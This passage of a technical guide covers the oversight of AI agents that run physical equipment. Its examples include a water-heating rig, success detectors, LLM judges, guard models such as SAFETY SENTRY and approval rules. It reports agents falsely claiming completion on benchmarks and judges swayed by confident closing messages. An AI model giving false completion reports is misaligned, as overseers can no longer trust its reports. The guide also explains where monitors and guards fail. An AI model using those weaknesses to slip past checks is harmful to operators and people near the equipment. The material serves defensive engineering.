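That reasoning assumes that the tank really holds 60 litres. If it held only 20, the same heat would bring the water to 54 °C, so the thermometer could be right and the level sensor wrong. The conflict proves that at least one instrument is faulty, and although it doesn't show which, that is enough reason not to label the task "complete".

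### Choosing a check

| Check | Suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sensor | Temperature, level, current, position | Its own faults, and conditions away from the sensor |
| Second instrument | Stuck or drifting sensors | Anything that affects both instruments |
| Camera with a success detector | Where objects ended up | Contact, small gaps, hidden objects |
| Second language model reading the log | Commands that could not have produced the result | Anything missing from the log |
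| Person | Leaks, odd noises, situations nobody planned for | Whatever the view or the available time leaves out |

When the goal is a physical quantity, a direct sensor is the natural way to check it. A second instrument is most useful if it works on a different principle, because the same fault is then less likely to affect both. For example, a scale under a water tank can confirm the level (60 litres of water weigh about 60 kg), and limescale on the level sensor would not affect the scale. Two identical thermometers next to a heater, however, would give the same wrong reading.

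A person is the usual last resort, but someone watching the same video the detector uses may have no more information to go on. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) had someone label 200 robot videos from public collections, and 65 were too ambiguous to label. Someone at the rig can put a separate thermometer in the water, which is a much better check than watching a recording.

### Success detectors

Many robot tasks have no convenient sensor to confirm completion. For example, nothing on an ordinary arm measures whether a mug is hanging on its rack. A success detector can judge such tasks from images. It is a vision-language model that takes the text instruction and pictures of the attempt and returns "success" or "failure". Researchers usually report its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it recognises, so random guessing scores 50%.

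*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is the broadest evaluation so far. It tested 13 detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Three quarters of the failures were unplanned, for example when a gripper closed without touching the object. Chen's tests were narrower but included a newer general model, GPT-6 Astra.

| Detector | Attempts judged | Balanced accuracy |
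|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | FailBench, average over 13 sources | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | FailBench, assembly of small parts | 60% |
| RoboJev | Familiar robot, 268 attempts | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, shown four images | Familiar robot, 268 attempts | 93.3% |
| RoboJev | Unfamiliar labs and robots, 459 attempts | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's base model | Unfamiliar labs and robots, 459 attempts | 79.4% |

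Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the 13 detectors, but on average about one in four of its judgements was wrong. Results depended mostly on what the images had to show. Detectors did well when an object had visibly moved or failed to move, but did little better than chance when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. The peg may take up a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues had a model find the decisive region of the image and cropped the image to it, which raised the average score by 2.3 points. Cropping corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong.

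When the pictures were unclear, the models tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning did not fix this. This makes false completion claims harder to catch, because the detector is biased in the same direction as the agent.

Specialised training helps on the equipment it covers, but perhaps not on other equipment. Training on robot attempts raised RoboJev's score from 88.1% to 95.2% on the robot it was trained on, but left it slightly below its base model elsewhere. In FailBench, all five specialised models that could be compared with their base models also did worse than them. Chen, who built RoboJev, looked at the test sets during development, so the RoboJev figures may be slightly too high.

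Newer general models seem better at checking completion. Astra scored 93.3% on the familiar-robot attempts, which come from the ArmnetBench collection. FailBench also samples ArmnetBench, and none of its detectors scored above 78% on its sample from that collection. The samples differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Detectors are also more accurate when they have more than the final image. On the unfamiliar robots, RoboJev ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time with ten images from the whole attempt, and 78% of the time with only the last image.

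#### Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models

Google DeepMind sells models that plan a robot's work and judge its progress, while another model moves the arm. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models detect success, with and without a time limit. In the timed version, models had to judge recorded robot runs five times a second and were scored on their latest available answer at each moment. Slow models did badly because an answer that was correct two seconds ago may be wrong now. In long tasks on real robots, the failure rate was 22%. Ending a sub-task too early or too late accounted for 4 percentage points of that, and bad plans and clumsy movements accounted for 9 points each.

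*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that the model read gauges, level indicators and digital displays correctly 86% of the time, or 93% when it could run code to zoom in, compared with 23% for its predecessor. On process equipment, a camera pointed at a dial or sight glass is therefore a cheap second instrument that needs no new wiring. But even with zooming, about one reading in 14 is wrong, which is too many for the only check.

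The next version judges success from video so that it can catch spills and slips during an attempt. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model identified when an event happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. The rig's valve lets in 0.16 litres in that time, which is well within tolerance. The model was much weaker at estimating how far a task had progressed, choosing the right one of five bands 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

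Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including where a malfunction could foreseeably damage property. The model could confirm that the rig's job is done, but the float switch has to work without it.

### A second language model reading the log

Instead of looking at the equipment, a second language model can read the record of the run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Engineers call such a model a judge. In June 2026, Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested judges on agents that claimed success when the software they were working on showed otherwise. None of the tasks was physical. They came from two benchmarks:

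- **tau2-bench** simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Advani used 9,876 runs by eight model families, of which 1,730 failed.
- **AppWorld** has agents use personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Advani used 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had recorded either success or failure in a database.

On tau2-bench, false success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. On AppWorld, where the models tested were even older, the share was 76%.

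The figure was only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also look at the state of the device and see whether the fix had worked. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain and 15 cases, but it fits the idea that independent checking discourages false claims as well as catching them.

#### Why the judges missed false claims

Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5. On tau2-bench, five judge models with five kinds of prompt reached at most 0.64, and giving them the full specification of the correct result did not help.

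A confident closing message such as "your refund has been processed" raised the judges' rating of completion by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the refund existed. Hiding the closing message raised the best judge's score from 0.58 to 0.64. On AppWorld, the judges saw only a list of commands, with no prose to mislead them, and the best still scored just 0.54. They tended to treat a long list as a sign of success, even if the agent had only looked things up.

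#### Simple classifiers

A classifier that counts words and pairs of words did far better. On tasks that weren't in its training data, it scored about 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld, where it counted commands instead of words. If a company could review one run in ten, using the classifier to choose them would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge and 10% for random selection.

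The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because they had learned from labelled runs on the same benchmark and the judges had not. Moving a classifier from airline to retail tasks cut its score to below 0.70, and raising it back to around 0.8 took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind. Half of the runs it flagged at the one-in-ten rate were false alarms. The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may well do better.

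On the rig, an agent that only looks things up would read the thermometer 40 times, never switch the heater on, and report that the water is hot. A fixed rule can catch this. If an engineer does use a judge, it should receive the sensor readings and the commands, but not the agent's closing message.

### What a check adds to a claim

The counts from CodeActionBench show how much a check could add. Of the claims of success that Lyu and colleagues recorded, 54 of 57 were true for GPT-6 Astra (95%) and 36 of 49 for Claude Opus 5 in the reference harness (73%). Suppose an independent check passes 98% of true claims and 5% of false ones. For Opus 5, it would pass $36 \times 0.98 = 35.3$ true claims and $13 \times 0.05 = 0.65$ false ones, so the share of passed claims that are true is

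$$\frac{35.3}{35.3 + 0.65} \approx 98\%.$$

The result for Astra is 99.7%. An agent with mediocre judgement and a good completion check would be more reliable than the best agent without such a check.

The 98% and 5% figures are assumptions, and cameras may do much worse. The table shows the same calculation for Opus 5 with success detectors of different quality, assuming that each recognises successes and failures equally well.

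| Check | True claims passed | False claims passed | Passed claims that are true | True claims rejected, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 73% | 0 |
| The assumed check | 98% | 5% | 98% | 1 |
| Detector on a familiar robot | 95% | 5% | 98% | 2 |
| Detector at the FailBench average | 77% | 23% | 90% | 8 |
| Detector on assembly tasks | 60% | 40% | 81% | 14 |

The last two rows probably understate false claims, since the detectors are biased towards "success". They also show that a weak check sends many finished jobs back for more work.

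A high success rate can make a completion check seem unnecessary. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that robots running Google's newest robotics model succeeded 96% of the time at sorting car parts into trays in Mercedes-Benz factories. An agent that always reported success there would be right 96% of the time but miss every failure, so a check has to be judged by how well it detects failures.

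#### Shared blind spots

The calculation assumes that the check's errors are independent of the agent's. Suppose four of Opus 5's 13 false claims came from a camera angle that made a block look seated, and the check uses the same camera. The check would then pass all four, plus 5% of the other nine, and the share of passed claims that are true would fall from 98% to 89%. If all 13 had the same cause, the check would pass all of them and the share would return to 73%.

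The three strongest detectors in FailBench all misjudged the same 134 attempts. If their errors had been independent, their individual error rates would have produced only 40 to 50 such attempts. Taking a majority vote among the three raised balanced accuracy from 76% to 78% at three times the cost, and the vote scored only 55% on assembly.

The overlap may be worse when the checker was trained on the agent's outputs. Chen trained RoboJev partly on labels from GPT-6 Astra, so it would be a questionable check on Astra's claims. In the simulated reactor experiments described earlier, asking a model to review its own proposals was the weakest option.

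Changing the kind of evidence helps more than adding another model. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but the detectors received only images. Cameras do worst at showing whether a peg has gone in, and a force sensor in the wrist could help with this. On the rig, a check that reads the agent's own thermometer passes every false claim caused by that thermometer's readings. A second thermometer at the bottom of the tank would cost very little.

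A test of whether a completion check passes fewer than 5% of false claims should use false claims the agent actually made, because those failures have already looked like successes once. Staged failures, such as a tank left half empty, are likely to be easier to spot. If the check passes none of 59 false claims, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$.

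### When the claim and the check disagree

If the agent claims success but the check fails, the harness should not record a success. It should take fresh readings and then return the condition that failed with its value, such as "temperature 40 °C, required 54 to 56 °C". The agent can continue if it has steps and time left. Otherwise, the stop sequence runs.

There should be a limit on how many times an agent can repeat a claim that the task is complete. If the check passes 5% of false claims and its errors are independent across attempts, an agent that claims success five times without fixing anything has a $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$ chance of having a false claim accepted. Allowing one or two repeats is reasonable, provided the relevant reading has changed since the previous claim.

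If the instruments contradict each other, the result is "unknown", the stop sequence runs, and someone inspects the sensors. The agent can't fix a broken thermometer, and asking it to try again may lead it to heat water that is already hot. Two thermometers can only reveal a conflict, but with three the harness could use the middle reading and report the thermometer that disagrees with the others.

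A success detector also needs an "unknown" output. RoboJev gives a probability, so an engineer could accept claims above 90%, reject those below 10% and send the rest to a person. Its probabilities were off by about 3 percentage points on average on the familiar robot but by 15 on unfamiliar ones, where the same cut-offs would let through more mistakes than the probabilities suggest.

**The agent claims failure and the check passes.** In CodeActionBench, Astra and Opus 5 reported failure in two of their 126 successful attempts. The agent may have noticed something that the end condition leaves out, such as a puddle in the camera image. A person should inspect the result before anyone uses it, which takes little time because these cases are so rare.

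If the check passes but the agent has not claimed completion, the harness can end the run itself. This would prevent missed stops like InternVL's in the household tests, wherever the end condition could detect that the goal had been reached.

Zhou and colleagues divide the handling of such exceptions into a local response, a decision about where the run goes next, and recovery of an earlier state. They were writing about software, where recovery can mean restoring a file. On the rig, water that is too cold needs more heating and water that is too hot has to cool, so the harness must check whether the reading is above or below the limit before it lets the agent continue.

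The log should record the agent's claim of completion and the check's result as separate entries, with the readings behind them, and keep both even after someone has settled any disagreement between them. After a few hundred runs, those entries show how often the agent falsely claims completion on this particular equipment, which no simulated benchmark can measure.

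## Deciding which actions need a person's confirmation

A completion check finds a mistake after the agent has made it. That is early enough if the rig's water is 5 °C too cold, but too late if the agent has poured the water away. For actions that can't be undone, the harness can require confirmation, a person's approval before it carries out a particular action or plan. Each request takes someone's time and delays the run, so an engineer has to decide which actions justify one.

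### Criteria for confirmation

The decision depends on whether the action is reversible, how much harm it could do, how much time there would be to correct it, and how certain the equipment's state is. Suppose the rig also has a drain valve that releases 20 litres a minute into an open floor drain. Its actions then sort as follows:

| Action | Undoing it | Worst likely harm | Time to correct | Ask? |
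|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a sensor | Nothing to undo | None | – | No |
| Shut the inlet or switch the heater off | Easy | Delay | – | No |
| Open the inlet for 30 seconds | Drain 5 litres | Slightly too much water | Minutes | No |
| Heater on, two instruments show 60 litres | Let the water cool | Overheated water | 17 minutes from 55 to 80 °C | No |
| Heater on, level readings disagree | Replace the heater | Element burns out in an empty tank | Perhaps seconds | Yes |
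| Open the drain at 20 °C | Refill in 6 minutes | Wasted water | 3 minutes until empty | No |
| Open the drain at 55 °C | Refill and reheat in 30 minutes | Someone at the drain gets scalded | Almost none | Yes |

The agent can shut the inlet and switch off the heater without confirmation because these actions bring the rig to its safe state, and 10 litres a minute could keep flowing in while someone considered the request. In a reactor that needs constant cooling, shutting the cooling-water valve would need confirmation because it is dangerous.

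The last two rows are the same command. To compare them, let $p$ be the chance that the command is a mistake, $L$ the loss if it is, and $c$ the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

$$p\,L > c.$$

Suppose one drain command in 20 is a mistake and answering a confirmation request takes the operator a minute. At 20 °C, a mistake wastes 6 minutes on refilling, so the expected loss is $0.05 \times 6 = 0.3$ minutes and asking isn't worth it. At 55 °C, a mistake wastes about 30 minutes, so the expected loss is 1.5 minutes and asking is worth it even without counting the risk of scalds. The formula assumes that the person always catches the mistake, which is optimistic. It also shouldn't be used for injuries, because nobody should weigh a scald against a minute of an operator's time. Any action that could hurt someone should require confirmation or an interlock, however rarely the agent gets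 it wrong.

Uncertainty about the state can override the other criteria. If the thermometer reads 20 °C but the heater has just run for 24 minutes, it is unclear whether the liquid to be drained is cold or hot, and the harness should treat it as hot, the more dangerous case.

A request also needs a deadline. If nobody answers by then, the harness should treat the silence as a refusal and, if the process is still moving, run the stop sequence.

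### Four ways to choose

The simplest method is a fixed list of tools that always need approval. Anyone can read and test such a list, and a persuasive message from the agent can't change it. But the list doesn't account for circumstances. If the drain tool is on it, operators have to approve many harmless cold drains, and if it isn't, hot drains also run without approval. An engineer can partly fix this by adding a separate cold-drain tool that needs no approval but that the controller blocks above 30 °C. The general drain tool still needs approval.

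A numeric threshold serves much the same purpose without a second tool, with the harness requiring confirmation whenever the water is above 30 °C. This is easy to test, but it relies on the thermometer and covers only the quantities someone thought to include. An agent can stay just below a threshold and still do harm through many small changes, as with the repeated 5 °C increases described earlier. A temperature limit also doesn't account for whether somebody still needs the water.

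A guard model is a second model that reads the task, the history and the proposed action before the harness carries the action out. It can take context into account, such as a user's request to keep the water for the afternoon. But it makes mistakes, and an engineer can't know how often it will make them on new equipment without testing it there.

The agent can also decide when to ask for confirmation. It has the most information about its own plan, but a misreading that leads it to a wrong action can also make it confident in that action. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found this problem in a vision-language model that reviewed a robot's possible movements and sometimes chose one when none would work.

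These methods work best together, with fixed lists and thresholds covering the known hazards. The guard model and the agent can add requests for confirmation, but they should not be able to remove one that a fixed rule requires.

### SAFETY SENTRY

Most guard models label an action as safe or unsafe. Chen, Hu and Wang (July 2026) argue in *SAFETY SENTRY* that this confuses whether the action is harmful in itself with whether this user wants it now. They also object to rules for whole categories of action, under which writing to a scratch file can trigger the same alarm as deleting a home directory. Their guard model chooses among three responses: execute, ask or refuse.

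#### How they trained it

Chen, Hu and Wang set up nine working office services, including code hosting, team chat, health records, password storage and email, and filled them with invented data. An agent carried out tasks on these services without safety checks. Two language models then labelled every action, and the researchers settled the disagreements. They added examples from five public benchmarks and held back the email service for a separate test, which left 7,767 actions for training and 1,436 for testing. They also reviewed the whole test set and report 92% human agreement with its labels.

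The labels follow 14 patterns, four for execute, five for ask and five for refuse. The five patterns for asking carry over well to equipment:

| Reason to ask | Possible case on the rig |
|---|---|
| A critical detail is missing | "Drain some water", with no amount |
| The authority is unclear | A message that the supervisor has approved a higher temperature |
| The effect is large and irreversible | Draining a full tank of hot water |
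| The target is ambiguous | "Open the valve", when there are two |
| Nobody has checked the current state | Heating on the assumption that the tank is full |

The guard itself is a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with additional training on these labels. It produces a probability for each response, $p_E$ for execute, $p_A$ for ask and $p_R$ for refuse. If refuse is the most probable, the guard refuses. Otherwise it executes only when

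$$\frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A} \ge \tau,$$

and asks if the ratio is lower. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ratio is 0.625, so the guard asks at the main threshold of $\tau = 0.68$ and executes at 0.5. An engineer can therefore make the guard more cautious without retraining it. The setting that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for the password service and 0.38 for a ticketing service, where mistakes matter less.

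#### Results

| Guard | Correct response | Asked needlessly | Executed without asking | Harmful actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY SENTRY | 91% | 5% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 14% | 15% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 8% | 27% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 4% | 58% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 52% | 23% | 47% | 56% |

The third column is the share of harmless actions that the guard sent to a person, and the fourth is the share of actions needing confirmation that it let through. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever sent a harmless action to a person, but it let through more than half of the actions that needed confirmation.

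The comparison favours SAFETY SENTRY because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same scheme as the test, while the other models had only instructions. On the email service, which was not in its training data, SAFETY SENTRY was right 85% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 81%, a difference of nine out of 198 actions. SAFETY SENTRY also asked for needless confirmation of 16% of the harmless actions there, three times its rate on the services it was trained on. A guard trained on one set of equipment would probably need retraining, or at least a new threshold, before being used on another.

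Chen and colleagues also tested identical actions with and without a note about the user's preferences that changed the correct response. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72% to 57% when it had to take the notes into account, while SAFETY SENTRY's barely changed. In a separate test, however, contradictory or outdated notes cut SAFETY SENTRY's accuracy from 87% to 81%, and it let through 12% of the actions that needed approval. On the rig, an old note saying that hot drains are fine on Tuesdays could likewise lead to a hot drain going ahead without the approval it needs.

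The guard took 1.57 seconds to review a step, and the rig's open inlet lets in about a quarter of a litre in that time. The guard's errors are a bigger worry than this delay. If it wrongly lets through 5% of the actions that need a person's confirmation, the chance that it lets through at least one of ten such actions is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$, assuming independent errors. All the tests involved office software, and Chen and colleagues recommend the guard as one layer of protection among several.

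### The 2023 rule for asking

A threshold such as 0.68 has no direct connection to how often the agent will be wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, gives a way to calculate when to ask based on an acceptable error rate. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a model's single best answer with a set of plausible ones.

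In one system, a language model wrote four possible next steps for a robot, and the software added a fifth option, "not listed here". The model then gave each option a probability. If only one option was plausible enough, the robot carried it out. Otherwise it asked a person to choose.

Calibration cases determine what counts as plausible enough. These are past situations in which someone has already marked the correct option. The score of each case is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly. With $N$ cases and an error target of $\epsilon$, the threshold $\hat q$ is

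$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil\text{-th smallest score},$$

and an option survives if its probability is at least $1 - \hat q$.

Take 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target. Since $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, every option with a probability of at least 0.20 survives. Now someone tells the rig's agent to let some water out:

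| Option | Probability | Survives? |
|---|---|---|
| Drain to 40 litres | 0.50 | Yes |
| Drain 10 litres | 0.30 | Yes |
| Empty the tank | 0.12 | No |
| Drain until the water stops steaming | 0.05 | No |
| Not listed here | 0.03 | No |

Two options remain, so the agent asks which one the person meant. If the instruction had been "drain to 40 litres" and the first option had a probability of 0.93, only that option would remain and the agent would act without asking.

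The rule works because the 99 scores divide the scale into 100 gaps, and the score of a new case is equally likely to fall into any of them. Ninety of the gaps lie below the 90th smallest score, so the rule keeps the correct option in at least 90% of new cases, however good or bad the model is. A poor model needs a person's help more often to reach the same target.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets someone might have collected. With any one set of 99 cases, the true rate is typically within 3 percentage points of 90%. Ren and colleagues wanted more certainty, so they used 400 cases and a stricter threshold. Labelling the 400 cases took between an hour and a half and four hours.

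A lower error target requires more cases. With 99 cases, the strictest usable target is 1%, which makes the threshold the largest score. A target of 0.1% would require 999 cases. The rule also gives all errors equal weight. In the example it discards "Empty the tank", even though emptying a hot tank by mistake would do far more harm than draining 10 litres too few. An agent could meet a 10% target while making most of its mistakes on dangerous actions, so those actions also need a fixed rule.

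#### Results on real robots

The language model in these tests was PaLM 2, from 2023.

| Task | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials in which it asked | Right plan without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food by preference | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 41% |
| Handling objects in a kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 62% |

The robots met both targets for choosing the right plan, but they asked for help in most trials. In the kitchen they completed the task only 76% of the time, because a robot can choose the right plan and still drop the object. The calculation assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the person answers correctly.

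Sorting took several steps, so errors could accumulate. If each of five steps had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole task would succeed only 59% of the time. Ren and colleagues scored each calibration sequence by its worst step to make the target success rate apply to the whole task.

#### How changed conditions break the guarantee

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, as the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The new case must come from the same mix of situations as the calibration cases, so that shuffling them together would make no difference. Otherwise, the new score is not equally likely to fall into each of the 100 gaps.

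On the rig, this could happen if new operators word their instructions differently, the supplier updates the model, or someone adds a second drain valve. If the correct option then falls below 0.20 in a quarter of cases, the agent will leave it out in those cases and will often act without asking. The threshold will still be 0.80, and the software will give no warning.

An engineer can detect this by continuing to label a sample of cases. If the error rate is still 10%, about three of the next 30 labeled cases should miss the correct option, and the chance of eight or more misses is below 1%. Eight misses would therefore be a good reason to withdraw the threshold and calibrate again. The agent should ask every time until the new calibration is finished.

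### Newer versions of the rule

Some later work tries to make robots ask for help less often. *CoFineLLM* (2025), for example, trains the language model so that fewer options pass the threshold. It reports smaller sets of options and fewer requests for help than with the methods it was compared against.

Yuan and colleagues dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system generates ten possible movements, predicts what each would lead to, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then chooses among the descriptions, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If only one movement passes the threshold, the robot performs it. If several options pass, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to take over the controls. Asking the person to take over would have helped in the kitchen, because the problem there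 was a weak grip, which clarifying the instruction couldn't fix.

On a real robot arm that placed a cup in one of two bins, an uncalibrated version of the method raised success by 45 percentage points when the instructions were clear but by only 15 when they were ambiguous. Adding the calibrated questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by another 15 points, or three trials in 20. The person had to steer for about 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when someone watched continuously and stepped in whenever they chose. Yuan and colleagues then trained the robot further on the corrections and recalibrated, because the old calibration cases no longer reflected how the robot behaved.

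In November 2026, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues went further in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* by calibrating a robot's requests for help on whether the whole task failed. Their robots use models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A small added component estimates how far each movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when the estimate is above a threshold.

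To choose the threshold, they ran complete tasks with several candidates and counted the failures. A candidate passes only if so few failures would be unlikely at a true failure rate equal to the target. With $F$ failures in $N$ tasks, $K$ candidates and an accepted risk $\delta$ of approving a bad one, the test is

$$\Pr(B \le F) \le \frac{\delta}{K}, \qquad B \sim \text{Binomial}(N, \epsilon).$$

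With 99 tasks, a target failure rate of 10%, ten candidates and $\delta = 5\%$, a candidate passes if it fails on at most two tasks. Liu and colleagues choose the passing candidate that requires confirmation least often.

In simulation, the robots met their success target in 11 of 12 settings and missed it by about one percentage point in the other. The targets were modest, though, at 35% to 80%, and the robots asked for help at between 14% and 66% of their decision points. The expert that answered these requests was a second trained model, and no person could answer that often.

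Choosing when to ask for help improved results. With one of the three models, the robot's average success rate was 63% without help, 66% when it asked at random moments, and 72% when it asked equally often but at moments the method selected. Liu and colleagues also let the robot add the expert's corrections to its memory. Because this changes how the robot behaves, they ran new calibration tasks after every update and found that the best threshold shifted.

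### Approving a plan or each action

The Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, requires human approval before its control-room agent performs any operation that writes to the control system. The accelerator supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations, and all of them usually lose at least half an hour when the beam is interrupted. The agent runs on a framework called Osprey, which writes a complete plan before it calls any tool (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, *Osprey*, 2025). In planning mode, operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before any are carried out. Each facility can require approval for every step or only for sensitive ones.

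In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) tested the agent on a measurement involving insertion devices, which are rows of magnets with an adjustable gap. A user asked it to look up each device's smallest and largest gap over the past three days, move the device through that range and back, and measure the beam size at 30 points along the way. The agent found the right control channels, retrieved the old data, wrote and ran a script, and plotted the results. The measurement took about an hour, and preparing it took a few minutes instead of the several hours an expert would need.

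Approving each movement would be impractical here. The script waits 5 seconds at each point for the device to settle and then measures for about a second, so an operator would get a request about every 6 seconds. Reading the script once is much easier, and it lets the operator see the full range of movement and the order of the steps, which single requests would not show. On the simulated chemical plant described earlier, an agent shut the process down with commands that were each permitted on their own. An operator reviewing them one at a time might well have approved them all.

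However, the plan may not include the range of movement, because the agent takes it from old data in a later step. An operator who approves the plan before that step is approving a range that nobody has seen yet. Osprey also lets operators review the generated code before it runs, and this review is more valuable for safety because the range is known by then.

#### When the equipment changes after approval

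A plan approved in advance also relies on the equipment staying as it was. Suppose the rig's agent proposes to drain 20 litres and refill the tank. The operator sees that the water is at 20 °C and approves. Before the plan begins, another program heats the water to 55 °C. The approved command to open the drain hasn't changed, but it's now dangerous.

Pausing a run for approval makes it more likely that an operator will approve an action based on outdated readings. Osprey saves the state of its software while it waits, and can resume hours later without losing anything. But the saved state contains only the software's record of the equipment, which keeps operating during the pause. By the time the operator responds, the readings may be hours old.

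Replanning raises a similar problem. After an error, Osprey can draw up a new plan that nobody has approved. At the Advanced Light Source, the rule on write operations still applies to the new plan. A harness that requests approval only at the start would need to request it again after replanning.

The remedy is to attach conditions to the approval. For the rig, they could read:

- Drain at most 20 litres.
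- Valid only while the water is below 30 °C, the heater is off and the level is between 58 and 62 litres.
- Expires after 10 minutes.

The harness takes new readings immediately before it opens the valve, and requests confirmation again if any condition has failed. It should also keep checking the temperature while the valve is open. During a long scan, the script should likewise keep checking the beam and devices and stop if any of them leaves its expected range, because nobody will be approving the individual movements.

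For most runs, it makes sense for a person to approve the whole plan with conditions, and for the agent to request separate confirmation just before any action that could cause irreversible harm.

### What the December 2025 guidance advises

Agencies in the United States, Australia and five other countries, including CISA, wrote the guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning the systems that control physical equipment. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings because the models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. By safety they mean physical safety, which they regard as ultimately a human responsibility.

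They advise operators to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. When AI is changing the control logic, they suggest three kinds of trigger for bringing in a person: a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor, or a change in the equipment's state. The rig's rule on hot drains uses a safety threshold, and its rule on conflicting level readings uses a reading from an alternative sensor.

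On failsafes, they recommend that:

- every process that uses AI can fall back to conventional automation or manual control
- operators set thresholds in advance for making that switch
- safety procedures cover the new ways in which the AI can fail, including how to bypass it
- logs identify the AI separately from people and other machines.

A fallback to manual control works only if someone still knows how to run the equipment, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills.

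The guidance is voluntary and gives no error rates. It also doesn't settle whether a person should approve each action or a whole plan. It cites delay as a reason to keep a person involved, but waiting for a person adds delay too, so a conventional controller has to handle any process that moves within seconds.

Deciding that a hot drain needs no approval is a safety decision, so under the advice on such decisions, an engineer shouldn't leave it to a language model, even a guard model such as SAFETY SENTRY. The guard could still send additional actions to a person for approval.

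### The case for autonomy within fixed bounds

The main alternative to confirmation is to let the agent act freely within limits that make every permitted action acceptable. Osprey also supports this, by letting a facility set a range for each control channel and list the channels the agent may or may not write to.

Letting an agent act within set bounds without confirmation avoids delays and reduces the number of requests people must answer. After the pump failure on the simulated chemical plant, less than five minutes could remain once the software had confirmed the fault, so an operator who took five minutes to answer a request could be too late. The rig needs four commands per run, so if every command needed approval, someone supervising ten rigs, each completing two runs an hour, would get 80 requests an hour, or one every 45 seconds. People who face that many requests tend to approve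 them by habit. The AI on the Yokkaichi distillation column already works within such bounds, although it isn't a language model.

The argument is only as good as the bounds, and an engineer has to check them in combination. On the rig, the 7-minute limit on the inlet and the 30-minute limit on the heater each look safe. But an agent that put in only 20 litres and then heated them for 30 minutes would supply enough energy to raise the temperature by

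$$\frac{6\ \text{kW} \times 1{,}800\ \text{s}}{20\ \text{kg} \times 4.19\ \text{kJ/(kg·K)}} \approx 129\ \text{K},$$

so the water would boil if the thermometer and the cut-out both failed. A second float switch that blocks the heater below 55 litres closes this gap. With that switch in place and hot drains excluded, filling and heating need no confirmation.

Bounds can't cover harm that nobody foresaw, and they don't show whether the agent is doing the right job. An agent can heat the wrong batch to exactly 55 °C without breaking any limit. A completion check afterwards is enough if the batch is easy to replace, but if it's irreplaceable, a person should confirm which batch it is before the agent turns on the heater.

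An agent acting within bounds still relies on a person's approval, which the person gave when setting the bounds. Changing a bound therefore requires at least as much care as approving a hot drain, and the agent should have no tool for changing one.

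## When a person's confirmation fails to prevent errors

When the rig's agent mistakenly asks to open the drain, confirmation helps only if the person who gets the request notices the mistake and refuses. People often approve mistaken requests because they get too many requests, know too little about the situation or have too little time. A long run of correct requests can also make them too trusting, and people who no longer run the process themselves may lose the skill to judge it. Most of the recent measurements come from software work, where people approve coding agents' commands. The evidence from physical equipment is mainly about alarms and autopilots.

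### Approval by habit

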